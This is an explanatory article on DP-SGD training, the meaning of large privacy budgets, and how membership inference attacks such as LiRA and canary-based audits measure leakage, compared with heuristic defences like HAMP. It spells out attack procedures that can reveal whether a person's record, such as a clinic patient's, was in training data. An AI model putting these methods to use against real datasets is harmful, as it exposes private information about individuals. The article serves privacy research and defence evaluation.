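# DP-SGD as a practical defence: how well it protects training data at large privacy budgets, compared with newer methods

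## What does DP-SGD guarantee, and when is its privacy budget large?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is a method of training machine-learning models that limits how much any single training record can influence the finished model. At every training step, it caps each record's contribution and adds random noise to the total. This provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), measures how strong that guarantee is. With a small ε, the model would have come out almost the same without any given person's data. The guarantee weakens as ε grows, and beyond some point it places almost no limit on a record's influence.

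The noise DP-SGD adds reduces accuracy, so developers who need an accurate model often end up with a large ε, which makes the formal guarantee very weak. Even so, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found that DP-SGD run this way leaked less than five rival defences. Explaining this result requires knowing what the guarantee covers and at which budgets it becomes too weak to matter.

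### Membership inference

Researchers usually test such defences with membership inference, in which an attacker with a trained model and a record tries to tell whether the record was in the training data. In the common method, as Aerni and colleagues describe it, the attacker computes a score from the model's output on the record, typically something close to the training loss, and guesses "member" when the score passes a threshold. This works because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on.

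Membership inference often reveals sensitive information, even though the attacker must already hold the record. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients of its HIV clinic. Anyone who can establish that a particular man's record was in the training set has learned his diagnosis, even if the model never reproduces any of his file. A limit on membership inference also constrains worse attacks, because an attacker who could extract a whole record from the model would know that the record was in the training set.

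Two rates describe how good an attack is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual members that the attacker labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. The two need to be read together, because an attacker can reach a TPR of 100% by labelling everybody a member, without learning anything. Patients have more reason to worry about an attacker who labels few people as members and is nearly always right, so evaluators now commonly report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, which means one non-member in a thousand is wrongly labelled. Random guessing at that FPR gives a TPR of 0.1%.

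### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ (delta). Doubling the privacy budget ε squares this factor, which is 2.7 at ε = 1, 55 at ε = 4 and about 3,000 at ε = 8.

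*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule of thumb that δ should be smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of training records. This is because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/N, but would not be private in any ordinary sense. For datasets of tens of thousands of records, δ is usually set to 1 in 100,000.

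Whatever the privacy budget, the guarantee holds for every dataset and every record, against an adversary with unlimited computing power, full knowledge of the algorithm and any side information. The same ε and δ also apply to anything computed from the finished model.

Researchers define "differ in one record" differently. Some add or remove a record, and others swap one record for another. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) points out that swapping requires twice as much noise for the same guarantee. Two papers that both report ε = 8 may therefore not offer the same guarantee.

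### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD modifies ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model through many small updates. Each step of the ordinary method takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each record, which is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the model's error on that record. It then averages these gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

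1. Sample a batch. Each record enters independently with probability q, so the batch holds B = qN records on average.
2. Clip. Compute the gradient of each record separately, and if its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients and add noise. Every coordinate of the sum receives Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
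4. Update. Divide the noisy sum by B and move the parameters against it, scaled by the learning rate η.
5. Account. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

In one line, with w for the parameters, g_i for the gradient of record i and ξ for standard Gaussian noise, the update is

w ← w − η × (1/B) × (Σ clip(g_i) + σC ξ).

Clipping has to come before the noise because noise can only hide a change of limited size. Once no gradient is longer than C, adding or removing one record shifts the sum of the gradients by at most C, while the noise has standard deviation σC in the same direction. In a step that uses the record, the attacker therefore has to tell a bell curve centred on 0 from one centred at most 1/σ standard deviations away. The two curves overlap almost entirely at σ = 4 and barely overlap at σ = 0.25.

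The accounting depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps. Sampling greatly lowers each step's privacy budget because any given record is left out of most steps. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula: if a step has budget ε for the records in the batch, its budget for the whole dataset is only ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). At q = 1%, a step with ε = 1 for the batch has a budget of about 0.017 for the whole dataset.

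Adding the losses from 1,000 such steps would give a total of 17. Developers use a privacy accountant, a numerical routine that tracks the losses across steps more precisely and certifies a much smaller total. Changing the accountant can therefore lower ε without changing the model, so Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, ask authors to name the one they used.

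Published budgets also tend to slightly understate the privacy loss. Most implementations shuffle the data and split it into fixed batches because this is faster, but the reported ε assumes that each record was sampled independently. Shuffling has a weaker provable guarantee than independent sampling. De and colleagues state that they leave out the privacy loss from tuning the training settings on the private data.

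### What a budget rules out

The definition turns directly into a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models on which the attacker answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of S is the attack's TPR, and if it was not, the probability of S is the FPR. Substituting both gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

At a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, a budget of ε = 1 caps the attacker's true positive rate at about 0.27%, only slightly above the 0.1% achieved by blind guessing. At ε = 4 the cap is 5.5%. From about ε = 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, the cap exceeds 100%, so this inequality no longer limits the true positive rate.

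A companion bound comes from applying the definition to the opposite answer, "not a member", with the two datasets exchanged:

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε.

This bound is always below 100%, but at ε = 8 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it still permits a true positive rate of about 99.97%.

The same arithmetic shows how much the released output can raise an attacker's suspicion that a target is in the data. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, the privacy blogger Ted gives the example of an attacker who is 10% sure at first. With ε = 7, the output can raise that to more than 99%. The table extends the calculation to other budgets (its last column ignores δ).

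| Budget ε | Factor e^ε | Highest TPR allowed at 0.1% FPR | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 50 | about 5 × 10^21 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

These are upper bounds, and an actual attack may fall far short of them. They apply to one fixed record over many hypothetical training runs, which differ in their random sampling and noise. By contrast, a claim that an attack finds 2% of the people in a dataset averages over people, some of whom may be much easier to find than others.

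### Why budgets grow

A developer can reduce ε by adding more noise, taking fewer steps or sampling fewer records per step, but all three tend to lower accuracy. The effect of noise is the most obvious. It is added to every parameter, so its norm grows with the size of the model, while the norm of a clipped gradient never exceeds C. Clipping also distorts the update because it shrinks large gradients but not small ones.

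The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. De and colleagues trained networks from scratch with DP-SGD and reached 56.8% accuracy at ε = 1, 65.9% at ε = 2, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8. An ordinary network trained on the same images without privacy protection exceeds 95%. De and colleagues' results came from a large network, big batches, several altered copies of each image and averaging of the parameters over time. DP-SGD reached 71.0% at ε = 8 with a smaller network in *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025).

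Accuracy has improved since then, mostly at small privacy budgets. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) raised it to 72.3% at ε = 1 by first training the network on synthetic images made without anyone's data. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 64.4% at ε = 1 and 72.8% at ε = 8 without such pretraining.

Accuracy at ε = 8 has changed much less. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026), Modi, Balaji and colleagues still put the state of the art at a little over 80% at ε of about 8, against 99% or more without privacy, a record partly due to extra training data. They also consider a guarantee with a factor of 3,000 in it to be of dubious worth. Rao and colleagues report 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, but their method protects only the images and treats the labels as public,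 which is a weaker guarantee than DP-SGD's.

Pretraining on public data can preserve accuracy at a small ε. If a developer first trains the network on ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, and uses DP-SGD only for the final adjustment to CIFAR-10, accuracy at ε = 1 rises to 94.7%. This is a limited test, because both datasets contain photographs of everyday things. Mokhtari and colleagues tried the same approach on EyePACS, a set of retinal scans for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, and measured the area under the curve, a score on which 50% is chance. They got 69.3% at ε = 1, 80.8% at ε = 8 and 83.6% without privacy. Raising ε from 1 to 8 therefore recovered most of the lost score on these medical images, which are closer to the kind of data people want to protect.

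Privacy budgets are much larger for larger problems. In *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification*, Kurakin and Geambasu (2022) reached 56% accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 9.8 × 10^8. Using batches 64 times as large for 64 times as many passes over the data reduced ε to 6.7 × 10^4 at about the same accuracy, but that ε is still far too large for a meaningful guarantee. When they trained without public data at a meaningful budget, accuracy fell to between 2% and 5%. De and colleagues later reached 32.4% at ε = 8, and Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% with a modified optimiser, but these error rates are still too high for deployment.

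Ertan and van Dijk argued in January 2026 that large privacy budgets result partly from the way the field analyses DP-SGD. They consider one pass over the data, split into M steps, and the worst-case adversary of the standard definition, who sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other records' gradients. Subtracting the known gradients leaves this adversary with M noisy numbers, one of which is shifted by 1/σ if the target's record was in the data. Without a shift, the largest of the M numbers is typically no more than √(2 ln M), so a shift bigger than that stands out.

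Their theorem makes this precise. Either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the adversary's advantage stays above a fixed floor. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold is σ ≈ 0.29. Below it, the adversary has an attack whose TPR exceeds its FPR by at least 44 percentage points. Bigger datasets hardly help, because the logarithm grows so slowly: with 5.8 billion records and batches of 256, the threshold is still about 0.17. If each record enters a batch independently, the same threshold applies with a somewhat lower floor.

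The paper concludes that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy and high accuracy under the worst-case definition. The privacy half of that conclusion is well supported and, if anything, understated. With noise at exactly the threshold, the accountant's lower bound on ε is 19.5 after one pass over CIFAR-10 and 219 after 25 passes, both far too high for a good guarantee.

The accuracy half rests on less convincing evidence from experiments. Noise at the threshold cut a standard network's accuracy from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes, but most of the training settings were chosen for noiseless training and then kept, and De and colleagues had already found that such settings can work very badly for DP-SGD. The small batches also hurt accuracy, because the update divides the noise by the batch size B. In the same experiments, accuracy with batches of 512 fell much less, from 79.5% to 61.9%. So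 the theorem rules out a strong worst-case guarantee at very low noise, which developers use when they want to match an unprotected model, but it does not rule out the 81.4% accuracy that De and colleagues reached at ε = 8.

### How large is large?

Researchers have no agreed threshold for a large privacy budget. OpenDP, which maintains a registry of deployments, notes that there are few guidelines for choosing a budget. Mokhtari and colleagues propose that researchers report results at budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 8, which they say cover both high and low privacy as the field usually understands them. A workable scale is to call a budget of about 1 small, up to 10 moderate, tens to hundreds large, and thousands or more vacuous.

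The generic limits do not line up with these ranges. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first limit stops constraining attacks at ε = 6.9, well inside the moderate range. It still makes sense to distinguish ε = 8 from ε = 8,000, because the generic limits hold for any differentially private algorithm. An analysis that uses the Gaussian shape of DP-SGD's noise gives a tighter limit for the same budget, which makes a substantial difference at 8 but none at 8,000.

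Privacy budgets vary widely in real deployments. According to *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* (2024), researchers who reverse-engineered Apple's iOS software found budgets of 6, 14 and 43. Aerni and colleagues mention deployments with guarantees as weak as ε = 50. The review *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that budgets span a wider range in industry than in academia, and that companies often disclose too little about theirs. It covers 140 deployments, according to its authors' announcement, *New accepted paper*.

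These figures need careful interpretation because Apple's systems, unlike DP-SGD, add noise on each user's device before any data leaves it, and because budgets differ in what they cover. A budget per contribution, for example, adds up quickly for a person who contributes several times a day. Still, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reasonably warns that organisations may use the label "differential privacy" to imply a protection that budgets of this size do not guarantee.

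## How is the leakage of a trained model measured?

A privacy budget limits what any attacker could learn, but it does not measure how much a particular model leaks. To measure that, researchers attack the model and count how often they succeed. The result depends heavily on the attack and the records it targets, and a poor choice of either can make a leaky model look safe.

### What average accuracy hides

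The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, falls below a threshold that is the same for every record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. On an even mix of training and non-training records, the attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

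That looks like a moderate leak, but the attack could not confidently identify any member. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. It was better at ruling images out, and was always right that the 1% with the highest losses were non-members.

Average accuracy hides this because it weights both kinds of error equally and averages them over everyone. Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first does any real harm. They therefore urged researchers to report the TPR at a very low FPR, and the ranking of published attacks changed when they did so themselves.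 One attack with an accuracy of only 53.5% found 2.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while several with accuracies above 59% found almost none.

### LiRA, step by step

A single loss threshold works badly because some records are harder than others. A model will usually have a low loss on an ordinary photograph of a truck, whether or not it trained on that photograph. A low loss on a very odd picture is much stronger evidence that the model trained on it. The attacker therefore needs to know what loss to expect for each record, with and without that record in the training data.

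The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), from the same paper, estimates this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the victim:

1. Train the shadow models. The attacker gathers data similar to the victim's and trains N models on random subsets, so that the target record is in half of them.
2. Score the record. Each shadow model gives the record's correct label some probability p, which the attacker converts to log(p / (1 − p)). The raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
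3. Fit two Gaussians. One describes the scores from models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and the other describes the scores from models that did not, with μ_out and σ²_out.
4. Compute the likelihood ratio. The attacker scores the record on the victim model and divides the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve.
5. Apply a threshold. The attacker answers "member" if the ratio is high enough. Evaluators usually set the threshold so that the FPR is 0.1%.

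In one line, the ratio is

Λ = N(score; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(score; μ_out, σ²_out).

Suppose an odd picture scores 0 on average with models that weren't trained on it and 4 with models that were, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the victim model gives it 3.5, that score is about 400 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For an easy picture with averages of 4.0 and 4.2, a score of 3.5 is about 0.9 times as likely for a member, so it barely helps the attacker.

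The Gaussians also let the attacker target very low FPRs. An attacker who only counts outcomes from 256 shadow models cannot target an FPR below one in 256, but a fitted curve extends beyond the observed scores. The attacker can use the same shadow models for every record in the dataset, since each record is in half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit in training more than 64 shadow models.

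On CIFAR-10, LiRA reached a true-positive rate (TPR) of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Using a separate threshold for each record instead of a single one raised the TPR from 0% to 1.7%. Converting the scores and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%, and querying the model on flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. LiRA's average accuracy was only slightly higher than the single threshold's, at 63.8% compared with 59.4%.

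LiRA assumes an attacker who has similar data and knows roughly how the victim model was trained. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the victim's, and wrongly guessing the network's design typically weakened it only slightly (in one case the TPR fell from 5% to 4%). However, the attack was weaker when the shadow models' data came from a different source.

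### Why a population average hides individual harm

Evaluators who report the TPR at a low FPR usually still calculate it over a whole dataset, which can hide the exposure of a single record. Aerni and colleagues illustrated this with an absurd defence they call "name and shame". It ignores every record except one, say Alice's, and publishes whether Alice is in the training data. Alice therefore has no privacy, even though the defence protects everybody else perfectly.

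Now suppose an evaluator attacks this defence over a dataset D of |D| records. The attacker is certain about Alice and can only guess about the others, so

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|.

With 50,000 records and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 0.102%, practically the same as blind guessing, so the defence passes. If the evaluator adds more records, the defence's score improves, but Alice is no safer.

Aerni and colleagues measured how uneven privacy is in practice, using 20,000 networks trained without a defence on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used 64 of these as shadow models for LiRA, attacked the other 19,936, and added up the same guesses in two ways.

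For the population figure, they computed the attack's TPR over all 50,000 images for each victim model and averaged the results, which gave 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. For the record-level figure, they measured how reliably the attacker could tell, for each image, which victims had trained on it. The TPR for the most vulnerable image was 99.9% at the same FPR. Each image had close to 10,000 trials as a member and as many as a non-member, so chance cannot explain the 99.9%.

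Vulnerability falls off quickly after the worst cases, so the TPR fell to 63% when Aerni and colleagues pooled the 500 most vulnerable images. Each network trained on only 25,000 images, which probably increased memorisation somewhat, but the 4% and 99.9% figures come from the same models and the same attack.

The record-level figure is also the right one to set beside differential privacy, whose guarantee covers each record separately.

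### Canaries

Measuring a false positive rate of one in a thousand takes many thousands of attempts. An evaluator who studies a single record gets only one attempt per model, and training 20,000 models for every defence is not practical. Aerni and colleagues instead spread the attempts over a group of canaries, which are planted records that stand in for the most vulnerable ones.

One evaluation uses 500 canaries and 64 models. Each canary is in the training data of exactly half the models, and the other 49,500 training images are the same for all of them. Each model in turn is the victim, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% means that 16 non-members are wrongly identified as members.

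Whether this works depends on the choice of canaries. Using 500 random images would only give the population figure of about 4%. Using the 500 most vulnerable images would still understate the worst case, and finding them takes thousands of models. Aerni and colleagues instead gave 500 ordinary images random wrong labels, and the attack's results on these closely matched its results on the single most vulnerable image.

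Mislabelled images make memorisation easier to detect. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck", a model that never trained on it will give "truck" a very low probability, while a model that memorised it will give "truck" a high one, so LiRA's two curves lie far apart. Carlini and colleagues had seen the same effect when they added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10. The mislabelled ones were easier to detect than correctly labelled images from another collection.

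Random labels also give the model no general rule to learn from the canaries, so learning some of them doesn't help it predict the others. Aerni and colleagues give the contrasting example of using many pictures of boats on land as canaries. The model would learn that boats can be on land, so each picture would affect it less than a single odd picture would.

Real datasets contain labelling mistakes too, so planted errors don't necessarily exaggerate the danger to real people. The most exposed images in the 20,000-model experiment included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and an aeroplane without wings. Auditors who test a differential privacy guarantee often design the worst record and dataset they can. Aerni and colleagues deliberately did not, because the case for a defence without guarantees is that such extremes are unrealistic.

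### Fitting the test to the defence

Mislabelled images are a good default canary for ordinary training, but they can fail badly elsewhere. Some methods learn mostly from images without labels, so a wrong label leaves almost no trace and the evaluator needs images that look unusual instead. Canaries can also interfere with a defence. Aerni and colleagues avoided images altered to fool the model when testing DP-SGD. Training on many such images at once makes the model partly resistant to them, so each one becomes easier to classify even if it was left out of training.

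LiRA relies on the model's confidence, so a defence that scrambles the reported confidences can defeat it without removing any memorisation. An adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, can instead use only the predicted label and check whether it stays correct when the image is shifted or flipped.

There is no systematic way to find the strongest canaries or attack for a given defence. A low leakage figure may therefore only mean that the evaluator's canaries or attack were too weak, and it is more trustworthy when the evaluator has tried hard to break the defence.

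### From attack success to an empirical epsilon

Researchers who study differential privacy often express an attack's success as a budget. To do so, they rearrange the guarantee's limit on the TPR: if an attack actually reaches a certain TPR and FPR, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack detects a canary in 50% of the training runs that included it and raises false alarms in 1% of the runs that didn't, the true ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. This lower limit is called the empirical epsilon. The proven budget is an upper limit, so the true ε lies between the two.

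These rates come from repeatedly training on the same dataset with and without one canary. Modi and colleagues, for example, trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without. The resulting estimates are uncertain. If an attack has no false positives in 200 runs, the formula gives an infinite ε, even though the true FPR could easily be 1%.

Auditors therefore replace each measured error rate with the highest rate that is still plausible given the count, usually the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval. For zero errors in 200 runs, this rate is about 1.8%. If an attack has 200 hits and no false alarms, the empirical epsilon is ln(0.982 / 0.018), or about 4.0, with 95% confidence.

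So an audit of 400 models cannot certify an epsilon above about 4 in this way, however good the attack. With 10,000 runs each way the limit rises only to 7.9, and certifying ε = 50 would take more than 10^22 runs. For DP-SGD with a budget in the thousands, the empirical epsilon would be far below the proven one even if the model leaked everything. The gap between the two numbers is therefore not evidence of protection, and whether strong attacks fail is more informative.

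The empirical epsilon also depends on the type of canary. Modi and colleagues audited the same small CIFAR-10 network, trained by DP-SGD with a proven epsilon of 10, with three types of canary. A mislabelled image gave an empirical epsilon of 0.47, an image altered to fool the model gave 1.14, and a canary built along the direction in which the training data varies least gave 2.93.

### Shortcuts that inflate it

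One common shortcut can push the empirical epsilon too high. The auditor uses the same models to choose the attack's threshold and to measure its success, trying many thresholds and reporting the best result, which is partly luck. A valid 95% lower limit should exceed the true value in at most one audit in twenty, and this practice removes that guarantee.

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results of earlier audits with methods that account for selection bias. The audits' lower limits on leakage fell by 5% to 93%. Without the correction, these limits had exceeded the proven budget up to four times as often as the audits' stated confidence allowed. Few people had noticed, because most audits find limits so far below the proven budget that an inflated figure still looks plausible.

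Auditors can correct for trying several thresholds in two standard ways. They can choose the threshold on some of the models and measure success on the others, or they can require higher confidence for each threshold (99.5% each for ten thresholds, to keep 95% overall). Both corrections lower the limit.

The other shortcut, called Gaussian extrapolation, is to assume that the attacker's task amounts to telling apart two bell curves of equal width. One measured pair of error rates then determines the distance between the curves, which determines ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the flawless attack on 400 models certifies an ε of about 26 with this assumption and 4.0 without it.

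Dorseuil and colleagues prefer this approach because it gives tighter limits and approximates DP-SGD well. Modi and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail when the training algorithm samples records at random, as DP-SGD does, or when the attacker sees only the final model. They recommend treating the assumption as a heuristic, which seems right when an audit's conclusion depends on it.

Modi and colleagues also reported one audit with and without the shortcuts. They trained models with DP-SGD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a proven ε of 10, and used a blank image as the canary. For the figures below without model reuse, half of the models were set aside for choosing the threshold.

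| Method | Empirical ε, 400 models | Empirical ε, 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Gaussian extrapolation only | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Reused models only | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The lowest figures may not be the closest to the truth. They are valid limits, but the rise from 0.18 to 0.89 suggests that 400 models are too few to show much. Setting aside a quarter of the 400 models instead of half lowered the Gaussian figure from 1.58 to 0.77, and setting aside three quarters raised it to 2.71. Differences of this size between two defences may mean nothing unless the audits used the same method and enough models.

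### Auditing with a single training run

Training a large model hundreds of times to audit it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) introduced a method that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data, and trains the model. The auditor then guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were left out, and can abstain on the rest.

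If the training method has a privacy budget of ε (ignoring δ), each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. Getting 90 out of 100 guesses right therefore shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6. The paper's main contribution is a proof that this holds even though all the guesses concern the same model and are not independent.

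Auditing with a single training run gives a looser lower bound on ε. On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues certified ε ≥ 1.8 against a proven budget of 4, with an auditor who could see every intermediate state of the model. Modi and colleagues ran a single-run audit of their DP-SGD network with 500 mislabelled images and got a bound of 0.20, less than half the 0.47 they had found with one mislabelled image and 400 models.

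Single-run audits are weaker partly because they give up shadow models. In the version that uses only the final model, Steinke and colleagues score a canary by how far its loss fell during training, without estimating what is normal for that record. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines the limits of the approach and attributes some of the weakness to the approach itself, even under the best choice of settings. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) works out when single-run audits are feasible, and *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports that the original method can fail to give any meaningful result under some settings.

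Newer single-run audits avoid some of this loss. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), for example, uses the canaries' scores directly instead of reducing them to yes-or-no guesses. Single-run audits can also have a form of the threshold problem, because auditors often try several numbers of guesses and report the best result. Aerni and colleagues compromise by training 64 models, which takes little enough computation to repeat for each defence but is still enough for LiRA.

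### A checklist for a fair comparison

Aerni and colleagues propose three rules for comparing defences, to which Modi and colleagues' work on audits adds a fourth.

1. Measure the most vulnerable records. The evaluator should report the TPR at a low FPR over canaries that resemble the worst-protected records, and explain why those canaries suit the defence.
2. Use a strong attack that takes the defence into account. Aerni and colleagues run several versions of LiRA and report the most successful one, since a real attacker would also choose the best available.
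3. Compare against well-tuned DP-SGD at equal accuracy. Of the five defences they re-examined, none had originally faced a DP-SGD baseline above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baselines typically had budgets of 8 or less, and so paid in accuracy for a guarantee that the rival defence did not offer. A fairer test sets a minimum accuracy, tunes both methods to leak as little as possible above it, and lets DP-SGD's ε grow as large as necessary.
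4. State the threat model, meaning what the attacker can see and do. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are not enough, because researchers use them inconsistently. Modi and colleagues ask whether the attacker sees every intermediate model or only the final one, and whether the attacker can plant only an ordinary input, such as an image, or can dictate the gradient it produces. DP-SGD's proven budget covers the strongest attacker on both counts, whereas most people who attack a released model see only the end result.

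## Does DP-SGD with a huge budget leak less than defences without guarantees?

On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD with a huge budget leaked less. Aerni and colleagues compared DP-SGD, at budgets above 3,000 and above 100 million, with five heuristic defences, which have no mathematical guarantee and are supported only by the attacks they have withstood. At similar accuracy, each heuristic defence leaked at least five times as much as DP-SGD about the most vulnerable records.

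### Earlier signs

Several groups had seen hints of this. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) tested many defences and concluded that differential privacy, combined with pretraining on other data, best protected both average and worst-case records, though it might reduce accuracy.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", which introduced LiRA, also tested the attack on small CIFAR-10 networks trained with DP-SGD. Clipping without noise weakened the attack considerably. With looser clipping and a very small amount of noise, LiRA did no better than chance, even though the provable budgets were very large. At a clipping threshold of 5, raising the noise multiplier from 0 to 0.2 lowered the networks' accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.1%. But these networks were far less accurate than a developer would want, and the test covered ordinary images rather than the most exposed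 ones.

*RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) compared a new defence, also called RelaxLoss, with eight others. DP-SGD was generally the most effective of the eight, even with so little noise that the researchers called its ε values meaninglessly large. They still preferred RelaxLoss because, at the same level of measured privacy, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 16% higher than DP-SGD's in relative terms.

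### Weak baselines

Papers that proposed new defences usually reported a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD's. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) made a typical comparison in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, which introduced a defence called HAMP. They ran standard DP-SGD at ε = 4 on three datasets of shopping, hospital and location records. DP-SGD leaked less than HAMP, with an average true positive rate of 0.36% compared with 0.8%, but it lowered accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, while HAMP lowered it by an average of 0.5 points over five datasets. Chen and Pattabiraman left DP-SGD out of the CIFAR-10 comparison because it lost too much accuracy there.

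Chen and Pattabiraman also tried weaker DP-SGD settings on the shopping records, where an undefended model had a TPR of 14.4%. Clipping gradients to a length of 10 with no noise cut this to 3.9% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Clipping to a length of 1 cut it to 0.67% but lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and adding noise at a budget of 62.5 cut it to 0.5% but lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. HAMP reached 0.4% with no loss of accuracy. They therefore called light noise or tight clipping "a viable defense", but an inferior one. This result favours HAMP, although the TPRs describe ordinary records, and the DP-SGD runs lacked the accuracy improvements that De and colleagues had published in 2022.

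Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, also fixed ε at 4. On shopping records, their DP-SGD model was 56.0% accurate, against 83.2% for an undefended model and 79.3% for their own defence, SELENA. They classified DP-SGD as a method with provable privacy and low accuracy, without considering DP-SGD run with little noise and no meaningful guarantee. Chen and colleagues used little noise, but they trained on only 12,000 images, and even their undefended CIFAR-10 networks reached just 70.5% and 73.8% accuracy.

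Aerni and colleagues instead treat DP-SGD as a heuristic defence and judge it by the attacks it withstands. They compare this to cryptography, where practitioners rely on algorithms such as AES that have no proof of security, because the provable alternatives need much more computation.

Ted, in *Paper highlight*, blames the weak comparisons on incentives rather than bad faith, but gives this as a personal opinion without hard data. In this view, stronger attacks and better baselines take extra work and can only make a new defence look worse and its paper harder to publish.

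### Bringing every defence to 88% accuracy

Aerni and colleagues re-implemented the five defences on CIFAR-10. Where a defence had settings that control privacy, they chose the most private settings that kept accuracy at 88% or more. Otherwise they followed the original papers. All the defences except self-supervised learning used the same network design. Self-supervised learning needed a different design to become accurate enough.

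They attacked each defence in two ways, each time with 64 models and 500 audited images. For the usual population figure, they ran standard LiRA on random, unaltered images. For the record-level figure, they replaced these images with canaries suited to the defence, and they also adapted the attack where LiRA looked weak. At an FPR of 0.1%, which they used throughout, the attacks on an undefended network had a TPR of 13.4% on ordinary images and 100% on canaries.

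### Lowering the model's confidence: HAMP and RelaxLoss

HAMP tries to remove the extra confidence models show on their training records. Ordinary training pushes the model to give the correct class a probability of 100%. HAMP lowers this target, for example to 60% in a two-class problem, and adds a penalty for confident predictions.

HAMP also alters the trained model's outputs. For each query, it replaces the model's probabilities with those the model gives to a randomly generated input, rearranged so that the classes keep their order. A prediction of 85%, 5% and 10% might become 50%, 20% and 30%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

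Standard LiRA, which relies on the probabilities, had a TPR of only 2.1% on ordinary images after this substitution. Aerni and colleagues then used only the predicted class. They queried the model on 18 flipped and shifted copies of each image, noted which copies it classified correctly, and used shadow models to learn which patterns are typical of members. The TPR nearly tripled on ordinary images and reached 28.5% on mislabelled canaries.

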